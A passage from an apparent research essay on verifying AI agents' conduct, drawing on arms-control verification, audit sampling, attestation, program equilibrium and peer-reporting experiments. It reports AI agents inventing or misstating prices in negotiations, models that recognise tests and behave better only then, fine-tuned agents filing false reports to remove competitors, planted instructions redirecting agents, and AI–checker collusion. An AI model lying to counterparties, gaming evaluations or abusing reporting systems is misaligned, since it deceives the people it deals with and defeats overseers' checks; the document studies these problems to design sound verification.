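Finally, the rule may depend on judgement. Gubrud and Altmann criticise an American directive for relying on a human operator to "select" targets without explaining what selecting involves. It could mean studying the scene for a minute or just saying "go" to whatever the computer proposes. They would replace the word with requirements that an inquiry can check. The commander must have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and must otherwise hold fire. The operator must take one unmistakable action to select a target if there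 is any doubt about which is meant, and another to start the attack.

Meeting such requirements can show that a person had the chance to judge, but not that they judged well. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) describes a missile strike that destroyed an Iranian school on 28 February 2026. It cites an investigation that blamed out-of-date data in an American targeting system, which still listed the school as a military compound. A full record of that attack might show that a human gave every order, even if those orders relied on out-of-date data.

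The firms could make their own rule easier to check in the same way. Grok 4.7's request that a wholesaler "match $2.45" was not clearly honest or dishonest. It would be a breach if the rule let an agent name a lower price only when it had sealed a matching quote. This stricter rule would also forbid some harmless haggling, and an agent could still hint at a cheaper supplier without naming a price.

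### What a 5% audit finds

The treaty organisation won't examine every attack, and the marketplace won't open every negotiation. If an auditor opens each record with probability a, and always recognises a breach in a record it opens, its chance of finding at least one of n breaches is

1 − (1 − a)^n.

| Breaches in the records | Chance of finding one, 5% audited | Chance of finding one, 20% audited |
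|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% |
| 60 | 95% | over 99.9% |

An auditor that reads one record in twenty will almost certainly discover a long campaign of breaches but miss a single one. The auditor must draw its sample after the firm has handed in its hashes, since otherwise the firm could put its lies in records it doesn't expect to be audited. If the auditor recognises only half of the breaches it reads, the chance of catching a campaign of 20 falls from 64% to 40%, and it can't find breaches that aren't in the records, however many records it samples.

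Discovering a campaign is not the same as preventing it. Suppose the manufacturer negotiates with hundreds of suppliers a year and gains 2 from each lie. If the audit finds any lie, the firm loses all these gains and pays a penalty of 8. With n lies it earns, on average,

2n × 0.95^n − 8 × (1 − 0.95^n).

The firm gains the most, about 9.6, by telling 15 or 16 lies, so the audit stops it from lying to everybody but doesn't make it honest. With a penalty of 38, the first lie would bring no profit and further lies would lose money.

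One reason small samples suit AI agents is that copies of a model tend to share its habits, so the auditor can look for a tendency to lie instead of a particular lie. If an agent lies in one negotiation in five, a sample of 20 will include at least one lie 99% of the time.

A single decisive breach, such as an attack that disables a rival's defences, leaves no such pattern. The auditor can instead open every record above a certain level of importance, as long as the violator doesn't decide which records are important. But an audit may still come too late. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, quotes the American defence official Paul Nitze, who considered verification effective if it detected a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit. An audit a year later can meet this test for a campaign that takes years to bring any benefit, but not for an attack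 that decides the conflict in a day. The prospect of later exposure may still discourage some violators from such an attack.

### Checking records without opening them

Every audit reveals the contents of some records, but a zero-knowledge proof can show that data satisfy a rule without revealing the data. For example, the manufacturer could prove that the price its agent named appears in a sealed quote with a valid signature from one of twenty known suppliers, without revealing which one. The marketplace could then check every quote instead of one in twenty.

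*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a system of this kind for the United States and Russia. Past treaties between the two countries counted missiles and bombers, which satellites and inspectors can see, and inferred the number of warheads from them. Warheads for shorter-range weapons are small and mobile, and treaties have mostly left them out.

Under this system, each warhead has a "passport", a chain of commitments covering its life. Whenever the owner moves, inspects or dismantles the warhead, the owner's inventory system adds a sealed entry and a short proof that the change obeyed the treaty, such as that the warhead didn't go to a forbidden location. Each entry depends on the one before, so a state that rewrote an old entry would have to change all the later ones, and the other side already holds their hashes. From time to time, either side can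 challenge the other to open selected past entries.

The two governments don't trust each other's cryptography either, so the system combines an American hash standard with a Russian one and stays secure as long as at least one of them does. Perry has published the code, and the research team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

The mathematics can prove only that the entries obey the rules, so the proofs would still be valid if a state never entered one of its warheads. Perry expects the two countries' inventories to be accurate because errors could lead to lost or stolen weapons, and because foreign intelligence might expose a false inventory. The first reason applies to the database a state uses itself, but a state determined to cheat might accept the risk of keeping a second, false one for the treaty. The occasional challenges help mainly if the other side has its own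 information to compare with the answers.

### Six layers for AI agreements

Baker and colleagues start from a different kind of rule, such as a requirement that developers test a powerful model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely. To verify compliance, inspectors must confirm that the declared uses of AI chips were described accurately and that nobody ran an undeclared project elsewhere. The proposal covers projects that use thousands of chips for months.

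It has six layers, each a largely separate way of checking both points. The first uses security features built into the chips to keep traces of what they have done. The second uses devices that intercept data passing between chips. The third uses sensors to measure quantities such as power use. Trusted computers then rerun parts of the declared work to check that it gives the same results and accounts for all the power. The other three rely on people, through protected whistleblowing, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

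Several layers can be much stronger than any one of them. If each had a 30% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were independent, the six together would catch it 88% of the time. But a corrupt supplier might compromise the chips, the network devices and the sensors at once. If those three layers always succeeded or failed together, they would count as one, and the figure would drop to 76%. (The 30% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how well the layers work.)

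Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get round the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The three proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | What it would prove | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement records (Gubrud and Altmann) | An accountable human ordered a particular attack | A design; armed forces already record remote attacks routinely |
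| Warhead passports (Perry) | Every declared change in an arsenal followed the treaty | Working code and a prototype |
| Six layers (Baker and colleagues) | Large computing projects used the declared models, data and code, and no others took place | Some chip security features and precedents for using whistleblowers and interviews; many of the devices remain unbuilt or untested |

Only engagement records deal directly with conduct. The six layers could establish which model a state's data centre was running, but a tested and properly declared model can still lie to a supplier or attack a hospital. Proving that it didn't would require records of what the agent sent and did.

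### When proof exposes the prover

Perry mentions what the political scientist Jane Vaynman calls the "transparency-security tradeoff". In a 2020 article on why arms control is so rare, Vaynman and Andrew Coe argued that evidence good enough to prove a state's compliance may also expose that state to attack. For example, an inspector who counts a country's missiles also learns where they are.

This can rule out an agreement that both sides want. Honest dealing is worth 2 a month more to the manufacturer than mutual lying. With a penalty of 8, an auditor has to open at least 20% of the monthly records to deter lying. Suppose the manufacturer loses c whenever a record is opened, because the record reveals its bargaining limits or its other suppliers. At a 20% audit rate it loses 0.2c a month on average, so the rule is worth having only if c is at most 10. If c is 12, the manufacturer can't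 accept an audit rate above about 17%, which is too low to deter lying, so the two firms would go on lying to each other although both would prefer honesty.

A heavier penalty makes an agreement easier because a lower audit rate is then enough to deter lying. The other remedies reduce c. Hashes reveal nothing about the records that stay closed, and Altmann's delay makes the opened ones less useful to an enemy. Mittelsteadt proposes inspecting only the parts of a weapon that fire it, which would form an open "verification zone". The rest could stay secret. Inspectors would trace where the firing commands come from. If any could come from a closed part, they would assume that AI might control the weapon.

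Nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker takes this openness about sensitive sites as a sign that states could also accept inspections of AI chips, if researchers first develop methods that protect the data on them.

Delaying the release of logs may protect AI agents less well than it protects soldiers. A drone's position during a battle is usually harmless to reveal a year later. But a rival could still learn from a negotiating agent's year-old log how to push it into a bad deal, if the firm still uses the same model. A defensive cyber agent's log might reveal which intrusions the agent fails to notice. The owner would have to replace the agent or repair the weakness before releasing the log, or offer a zero-knowledge proof instead.

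### Agreements without inspectors

Nearly 40% of the 128 arms control agreements that Wan and colleagues analysed at a research event in April 2026 have no oversight of any kind. The agreements date from 1817 to 2021 and come from a database at Uppsala University. The rest fall into three levels of oversight. At the highest, an independent body checks what states do. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third, they can only raise concerns with each other.

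New verified agreements have also become rare. States concluded 17 in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. It expired in February 2026 without a successor, so there is currently no treaty for Perry's warhead passports to support.

Wan and colleagues call the lack of oversight a political choice, but the tradeoff between transparency and security may have left states no other option in some of the agreements. Counting agreements can't show which explanation is right, and it reveals little about compliance. Gubrud and Altmann list several bans that states regularly respect despite having no compliance measures, including those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. States may keep such rules because breaking them would bring little military advantage, whereas autonomous weapons could bring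 a large one.

### Where the talks on autonomous weapons stand

A group of experts from states has formally discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, advised any state that wanted an agreement to build on the group's draft text. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under this draft, states would have to investigate and report possible violations through their own mechanisms. The draft included no duty to keep records of attacks and no international inspectors.

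The experts adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version no longer refers to explainability or traceability. Without traceability, an inquiry would have little to examine. A few days later, Russia told a preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own forms of human control, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. That would leave outside inspectors with no common standard to apply.

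The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that members agreed to spend two years working out an instrument but did not commit to binding rules. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) notes that the experts may still recommend a binding protocol. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

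Wan and colleagues recommend that willing states negotiate outside the convention, as others did for the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. That treaty gained 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China did not sign it. Altmann suggests that states could start recording their attacks voluntarily, without a treaty, and leave hashes of the recordings with an intermediary they trust, who could later confirm that a recording is authentic. A state could then answer a false accusation with evidence, but it could also withhold recordings that would incriminate it.

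## Checking an agent before the interaction

Sealed records help only after a breach. With a software agent, the other side can also examine it before the interaction and refuse to deal with it if it would break the rule.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. One computer runs all the programs, and each program can read the others before it acts. Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier will negotiate only once, so neither can threaten to retaliate later. Each submits a program that complies if the other program is identical to itself and invents offers otherwise.

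The two texts match, so both programs comply and each firm earns 3. If the manufacturer submits anything else, the supplier's program finds a difference and lies. The manufacturer then gets 1 if its new program also lies and 0 if it complies, so it does better to keep the original. The supplier is in the same position. A set of programs is called a program equilibrium if no player can gain by replacing only its own program.

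This method does not require patient agents, because each program responds to a breach in the same round. It would work even in the last month of a relationship, when ordinary reciprocity fails. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for these games, so such programs can sustain much the same payoffs as patient players can in a repeated game. Bad equilibria remain, since two programs that lie to everybody are also in equilibrium.

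The weakness of this check is that the two programs must be identical. In AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld points out that one extra space would make both programs lie. So would rewording the same rule, for example as "if the programs differ, invent offers; otherwise comply". Two firms could agree on the exact text beforehand, but agents written by different companies at different times will almost never match. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A list of approved programs would help a little, but somebody would have to examine each one first.

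A looser comparison is easier to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which some programs only checked for a particular word in the opponent's code. As he remembers it, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

### Asking for a proof

Barasz and colleagues replace the comparison with a proof. Their program, FairBot, complies if it can prove from the other program's code that the other program will comply when dealing with FairBot, and lies otherwise. As long as FairBot's proof system proves only true statements, no program can lie to FairBot while FairBot complies.

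A FairBot complies if it finds a proof that the other agent will comply, and otherwise it lies. When two FairBots meet, a theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that both comply. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Here, S is "both programs comply". If S is provable, each program will find a proof that the other complies and will therefore comply, which makes S true. The formal system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S, and both programs comply. The programs can have different code and even be written in different languages.

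Small changes in design can reverse the outcome. Two programs that each comply unless they can prove the other will lie end up lying to each other, even though this rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's, because the same argument now applies to the statement "both programs lie". *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) presents several similar surprises, all in settings where each side can see exactly how the other works. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) show that when the trusting program meets a version of FairBot with a limit on the length of its proofs, the trusting program complies and the other lies to it. In the running example, the trusting program gets 0 and its opponent gets 5. A firm that wants protection should therefore require proof that the other agent will comply, rather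 than accept a lack of proof that it will breach.

FairBot also complies with a program that is always honest. Barasz and colleagues see this as a flaw, since FairBot could earn more by lying to that program. Their improved program, PrudentBot, complies with FairBot and with copies of itself but lies to the always-honest program. Lying there may be a good strategy, but under a conduct rule it would be a breach against the most reliable partner available.

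### Running the other program

Today's agents are large neural networks. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what such a network will do. But it is easy to run one. Oesterheld (2018) proposed in *Robust program equilibrium* a program that complies immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response.

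Two such programs would simulate each other forever if each did not have a small probability, ε, of complying without running a simulation. Eventually one of the simulated programs complies this way, and every program before it in the chain copies that. If ε is 0.05, the chain averages 20 runs.

Suppose the supplier uses this program and the manufacturer submits one that always lies. The supplier's program complies 5% of the time and lies the rest, so the manufacturer averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, when it could have had 3. Lying constantly gains the manufacturer nothing if ε is at most 1/2, and lying occasionally gains it nothing if ε is at most 1/3. The limits on forgiveness under tit-for-tat are the same, which fits Oesterheld's remark that the program resembles tit-for-tat.

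With three players, each program has to simulate two others. At ε = 0.05, each run starts an average of 1.9 new simulations, so the simulations multiply without end. Also, if the second program lies in a simulation, the first can't tell whether the second was cheating or punishing the third. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs access to the same random numbers. They also prove that, without shared random numbers, programs based on simulation can't reach all of Tennenholtz's equilibria.

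Simulating the other agent works only if it can't tell that it is being simulated. An agent that could tell would comply in the simulation, then lie in the real negotiation and get the payoff of 5.

### Showing one agent and running another

Tennenholtz assumes that the computer runs exactly the programs that the players can read. Duclaux and colleagues proved that inspection adds nothing if each player can instead change what its program does without changing what the other side observes. The only pure equilibria are then those of the original game, so both firms in the example lie.

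Partial information about an opponent can still be enough for cooperation. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, eight short programs played a prisoner's dilemma, and each received only a hint about which program it faced. In one version, a program cooperated if it was at least 80% confident that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When the hint removed 47% of the uncertainty, the only equilibria were mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. When programs needed only 50% confidence, removing 7% or 14% of the uncertainty was enough, depending on the type of hint. These figures apply to those eight programs, and the same thresholds should not be expected for language models.

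The firms could let the marketplace run both agents, as Tennenholtz's computer does, but they would have to trust it with their models and instructions. Attestation lets each firm keep its agent on its own machines. As the agent's software loads, a chip in the machine computes a hash of it. The chip then uses a secret key that the chipmaker built in to sign the hash together with a random number that the supplier has just chosen. The supplier checks the signature against the chipmaker's public key and compares the hash with that of the agent it inspected. The random number prevents the manufacturer from reusing an old attestation.

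Attestation shows which software a particular chip loaded. It doesn't show that the emails came from that software, so the attested agent also has to sign each message with a key that nobody else holds. The hash must cover the agent's instructions and tools as well as the model, and even then an attested agent can be dishonest.

According to Baker and colleagues, some of the necessary security features are already common in AI chips because they also protect against hackers. These features are much less reliable when a state owns the chips and can tamper with them, or when it distrusts the supplier. Checking that a finished chip matches its published design is also still an unsolved problem. Attestation may therefore be good enough for two firms that trust the same chipmaker, but not yet for two hostile states.

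A proof of computation checks an agent's output rather than the machine it runs on. In the simplest form, an inspector with a copy of the agent reruns a sample of its work and compares the outputs. The inspector has to control for hardware, because the same model can produce slightly different output on different machines. A zero-knowledge proof could also show that a message came from a particular model.

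Attestation needs little computing, but the firms may have to replace insecure chips. Rerunning 5% of an agent's work takes about 5% more computing and requires machines that both sides trust. Producing a zero-knowledge proof for a large model has so far taken much more computing than running the model, which makes such proofs hard to use for every message.

### Whether anyone can read the agent

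A verified copy of an agent is of limited use to a rival that can't understand it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network's parameters as incomprehensible to other agents. Two networks with quite different parameters can also behave alike.

The firms could still compare hashes to check that they use the same model, but a match would not show that the model will comply. Tennenholtz's program can rely on a match because its text makes it comply when it meets a copy of itself. Two copies of a model that invents quotes will pass the comparison and then lie to each other. The firms' instructions also have to differ, at least in their price limits, and an instruction to lie could be in the part that the comparison leaves out.

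Another option is for each language model to write a short program that negotiates for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether models can read and write such programs. They first showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84% after they replaced all names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

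An inspector could answer this question more reliably by running the program for ten rounds, which is how Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner obtained the correct answers. Reading the program matters more for behaviour that a short run would miss, such as a lie in the fiftieth month, but the test didn't cover such behaviour.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play ten rounds against each other, with the same payoffs as the manufacturer and the supplier. They rewrote their programs nine times, each time after seeing the opponent's previous version. Some copies were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the copies told to deceive often wrote code that a GPT-4o judge classed as a feint, designed mainly to mislead the opponent. They did not score much higher than their opponents. But when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner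 simulated which types would spread, a population of deceivers was stable, as was a population of cooperators.

The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first attempt. Later they became simpler and mostly reacted to the opponent's moves, much like tit-for-tat. Ordinary reciprocity over the ten rounds may therefore explain most of the cooperation. A single-round game would show more clearly whether language models can cooperate by reading each other's code.

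### What a rival gains by looking

Lin and colleagues gave a language model the opponent's program and had it write a best reply, then revise it using the resulting payoffs and software tests. They report that this worked in coordination games and in a task where players gather food together. Both players benefit in such games when one understands the other, but in a price negotiation, the best reply to an always-honest program is to lie to it.

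The supplier might also discover the highest price the manufacturer would accept and ask for it. With a copy of the agent, it could rehearse the negotiation many times and use whichever messages got the highest price. Inspection therefore creates the same conflict between transparency and security as audits do, and the manufacturer will refuse it if it would lose more from worse prices than it would gain from honest dealing.

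A neutral inspector could examine both agents and report only whether they passed. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* studies another solution, in which each agent's program reveals private information depending on the other's program. For example, the manufacturer's agent could disclose a cost figure only to a program that will disclose one in return.

Outsiders may have reason to oppose inspection, since it could also help a cartel. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation in their model as collusion, for example between an AI system and a second system that is supposed to check its work. They suggest controlling how much agents can learn about each other.

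### Changes after the inspection

The programs in Tennenholtz's model run once and stop. A negotiating agent may work for weeks, and it reads emails and web pages that nobody had seen when it was inspected. An instruction planted in one of these can change what the agent does without changing its parameters. A fresh attestation with every message would reveal a replaced model or an edited prompt, but not the effect of something the agent has read. The firms could limit what it reads, but that would make it less useful.

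Firms also have good reasons to change an agent, such as fixing a security flaw. The rule could require notice and a new inspection for each update, but a firm under attack might not be able to wait for the inspection.

Inspection also covers only the agent. If a manager at the manufacturer phones the supplier and invents a quote, the attested software has still followed the rule. So the firms would have to agree that only signed messages from inspected agents count as offers or as claims about offers.

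### Testing instead of reading

If nobody can tell how an agent will behave by inspecting it, the marketplace can still run it through simulated negotiations and see whether it lies. This suits AI agents because a tester can run hundreds of copies cheaply. An agent that lies in 1% of negotiations has about a 5% chance of completing 299 tests without lying. About 300 tests without a lie are therefore good evidence that an agent lies less than 1% of the time, provided the tests resemble its real work.

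The firm must also use the same agent that was tested, so testing needs attestation to link that agent to the one that negotiates. In a similar plan by Baker and colleagues, inspectors first establish which models, data and code a developer used, and then test them. They add that someone must still show that the tests measure the danger the rule addresses.

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Developers and outside evaluators have reported that recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks artificial, and that some behave better when they do. These reports come mainly from safety evaluations, so we can't infer from them how often an agent would recognise a simulated supplier.

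Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and never lies in the ones it recognises. A clean record over 300 tests then shows only that it lies in less than 10% of real negotiations. If it recognises 99% of tests, the same record is compatible with lying in every real negotiation. More tests help only if the agent fails to recognise some of them. Duclaux and colleagues likewise argue that when another party can only test a program from outside, testing can deter the program only if it can't tell a test from the real interaction.

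The marketplace could therefore mix tests into the agent's ordinary work by creating false suppliers. If one supplier in ten is false and the agent can't tell which, each lie has a 10% chance of being told to the marketplace. By the deterrence formula from the first section, the penalty would have to be at least 18 to make a lie unprofitable. The test then becomes inspection during the interaction, and the marketplace has to continue it for as long as the agent works. The false suppliers would also waste some of the firms' time on deals that can't happen.

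### Hardware that blocks the act

A device can also stop an agent from carrying out a forbidden act, so nobody needs to predict whether the agent would try. This works only if the device can recognise the act from what passes through it.

| Rule | What the device checks | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Run only the inspected model | The model's signature when it loads | A model on an undeclared machine |
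| Do not connect to protected networks | The destination of each connection | An attack through somebody else's computer |
| Do not fire without a human order | Whether the operator's key is present | An order given without thought |
| Name a rival price only with a signed offer | The signature, in a fixed message format | A hint in free text |
| Do not lie | Nothing it can measure | Nearly everything |

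A chip cannot detect a lie without access to the facts, so the firms would need a narrower rule, such as the fourth in the table.

The rule "do not attack third parties" is easier to support with hardware. Two states could fit their agents' servers with devices that block connections to listed hospitals and power companies. A stricter device would allow connections only to approved addresses. This would stop many indirect attacks too, but it would also prevent a defensive agent from following an intruder to a new address. Blocking has to be very reliable. If a device stops 99% of forbidden connections and its failures are independent, an agent that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and software can make 100 attempts in a few minutes.

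Firms could add some versions of Baker and colleagues' interception devices to existing chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip. The devices are designed mainly to detect violations, and Baker and colleagues urge caution about any that could also enforce a rule. A device that can stop a state's agents from attacking a hospital may also be able to shut down the state's defences, and a rival that gained control of the device could do so at the start of a war. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This protects against abuse, but a device that has to wait for approval will be too slow to stop an attack that takes seconds. For such attacks, the states would have to agree beforehand on exactly what the device blocks.

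## Peer reporting, reputation and exclusion

In the last section, the marketplace had to plant false suppliers among the real ones to catch a lying agent. Real suppliers may already have the information needed to catch a lie. When Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it currently paid $1.00 for soda, its old supplier knew that the price was $1.35, so the two could have exposed the lie by sharing this information. Peers can also act on what they know by reporting a violator, warning others or refusing to deal with it.

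### When the whole community responds

Retaliation between two agents is a weak deterrent if they rarely meet. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, extended the theory of repeated games to agents that change partners. In this setting, an agent that cheats one partner faces sanctions from others. If each agent carries a label that the community updates by a fixed rule, the community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome. Kandori also gave an example in which cooperation survives even though each agent knows only its own experience.

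Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, note that small groups can exclude a violator because members see each other's conduct. Large groups may have to rely on contagion, in which an agent that has been cheated stops cooperating with its later partners, and those partners then do the same. The threat can deter cheating, but if anyone carries it out, many honest agents suffer.

Sharing evidence makes punishment more accurate. Suppose the manufacturer buys from 20 suppliers, each with an independent alarm that catches 20% of lies and goes off in 5% of honest months. If all 20 punished the manufacturer whenever any alarm went off, they would punish an honest one in 64% of months. If they waited for at least four alarms in the same month, that would fall to 1.6%, and they would still punish a manufacturer that lied to all 20 in 59% of months. Pooling therefore raises the ratio of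 q to f from 4 to about 37. But it does little against a manufacturer that lies to one supplier a month, which they would punish in only 2.4% of months.

### Who pays for a boycott

*A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2019) tested a boycott among agents that learn by trial and error. Five agents gathered apples in a simulated field, where a rule barred them from taking more than three at a time. Four followed the rule, and one took up to five at a time. The researchers trained the four to maximise their own harvest minus B times the violator's harvest, so a higher B made them more willing to give up apples to deprive the violator.

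| Boycott strength B | Violator's harvest | Average harvest of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,063 | 976 |
| 0.5 | 1,014 | 964 |
| 1 | 892 | 950 |
| 2 | 818 | 910 |

When all five kept the rule, they averaged 985. Breaking it therefore still left an agent better off at B = 0.5 but not at B = 1. The experiment favoured the boycott, because its detector made no mistakes and 80% of the agents complied by design. Sun and colleagues left the effect of detection errors as an open question.

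The boycott also reduced the honest agents' harvests. They took part because the researchers had built participation into their rewards. An agent rewarded only for harvesting apples would probably have left the boycott to the others.

Peer punishment has the same problem. In the Hierarchical Game, deterring a free-rider cost the manager 5 tokens, and a round of full contributions from that worker was worth 6.4 tokens to each of the others. If any agent could punish at this price, the punisher would gain a net 1.4 tokens and each bystander 6.4, so everyone would prefer someone else to do it.

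A model that works this out may cooperate less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) studied peer sanctions in a public goods game and found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, cooperated less. That fits the calculation above but doesn't show that the models made it.

### False reports against competitors

An agent usually gives up less by reporting another agent than by boycotting it, and it can profit if the report removes a competitor. A reporting system may therefore attract too many accusations instead of too few.

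Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three simulated environments. In the first, marketing agents wrote social media posts and competed for the votes of 64 simulated users, under advertising rules adapted from Meta's. In the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request and five simulated users chose the better answer, under rules adapted from OpenAI's. In the third, agents fished under rules from a United Nations code on responsible fishing, in a shared lake where the fish stock could collapse if they took too much.

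Each simulation ran for up to 15 rounds, with equal numbers of good and bad agents. In some runs, the researchers made the bad agents by fine-tuning a Qwen model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They trained the good agents on good advice and secure code. In other runs, they used prompts. The mildest prompt told the bad agents to win at all costs, a stronger one hinted that they could use the enforcement system to eliminate competitors, and the strongest told them to do so by filing reports.

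Any agent could report any other. In the first version of the system, the platform immediately removed every reported agent, which then earned nothing more. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which agents had really broken a rule.

The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules much more often than the good ones. In the social media and chatbot environments, they also filed many false reports, although nobody had trained or told them to. One wrote in its reasoning that "it's always good to eliminate competition." The platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. The same thing happened with a different base model, GPT-OSS-120B.

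In the fishing environment, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt explain this by self-interest, since a fishing agent gains most by removing agents that overfish, whereas removing any competitor leaves more votes for a marketing agent. Agents prompted to win at all costs were less selective and reported so many others that the fishing runs collapsed within three rounds.

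The chatbot prompt may have encouraged some of the abuse. A single sentence in it told every agent to think about its place on the leaderboard and whether to report its last opponent. But the good agents received the same prompt and filed a much smaller share of false reports.

### Five ways to treat a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

- **Naive** removes every agent that somebody reports.
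- **Checked** has a small language model, the verifier, examine the reported agent's last three rounds. The platform removes the agent only if the verifier finds a clear violation. A false reporter loses nothing and can try again next round.
- **Backfire** adds a penalty to Checked. If the verifier rejects a report, the platform removes the reporter.
- **RepVote** gives each agent a reputation based on its past reports. A report adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score, and the verifier examines the target only when the score reaches 2/3.
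- **EscRepVote** works like RepVote, but each further false report costs the reporter more than the one before.

If the verifier has accepted v of an agent's reports and rejected f, its reputation under RepVote is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent starts at 2/3, so its first report is enough to trigger a check. Under EscRepVote, the first false report counts as k, the next as 2k, then 3k, and so on. The reputation becomes

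(2 + v) / (3 + v + k × f(f + 1)/2).

An agent with five valid and five false reports has a reputation of 7/13, or 0.54, under RepVote. Under EscRepVote with k = 3, the false reports count as 3 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 15 = 45, so its reputation is 7/53, or 0.13. Two such agents can trigger a check together under RepVote, but it takes six under EscRepVote.

Escalation makes it hard for an agent to build up a good record and then use it to make false reports. To keep a reputation of at least 2/3 under RepVote, an agent needs two valid reports for every false one. Under EscRepVote, it needs 6 valid reports to offset one false report, 18 to offset two and 90 to offset five. An agent that makes 300 reports could therefore include 100 false ones under RepVote but only 9 under EscRepVote.

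EscRepVote also penalizes honest reporters who sometimes make mistakes. Ye and Steinhardt proved that the reputation of any agent with a constant share of false reports eventually falls to zero. If an honest supplier is wrong 5% of the time, its reputation is 0.84 after 20 reports but 0.64 after 120, too low for its report alone to trigger a check. This makes little difference over 15 rounds, but a permanent marketplace would have to eventually stop counting old mistakes.

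### Which mechanism removed the right agents

The table gives each mechanism's score in all 12 settings. The score reflects how many violators the platform removed for a given share of compliant agents removed. Random removal scores 1, and higher is better.

| Environment and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
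| Social media, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media, hinted to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Social media, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hinted to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
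| Chatbots, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing, hinted to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Backfire, a mechanism that soon removes agents that file many false reports, had the best score in five of the six settings where the prompt hinted at or demanded abuse. But among chatbots with fine-tuned bad agents it scored 0.72, which was worse than random and the lowest score in the table.

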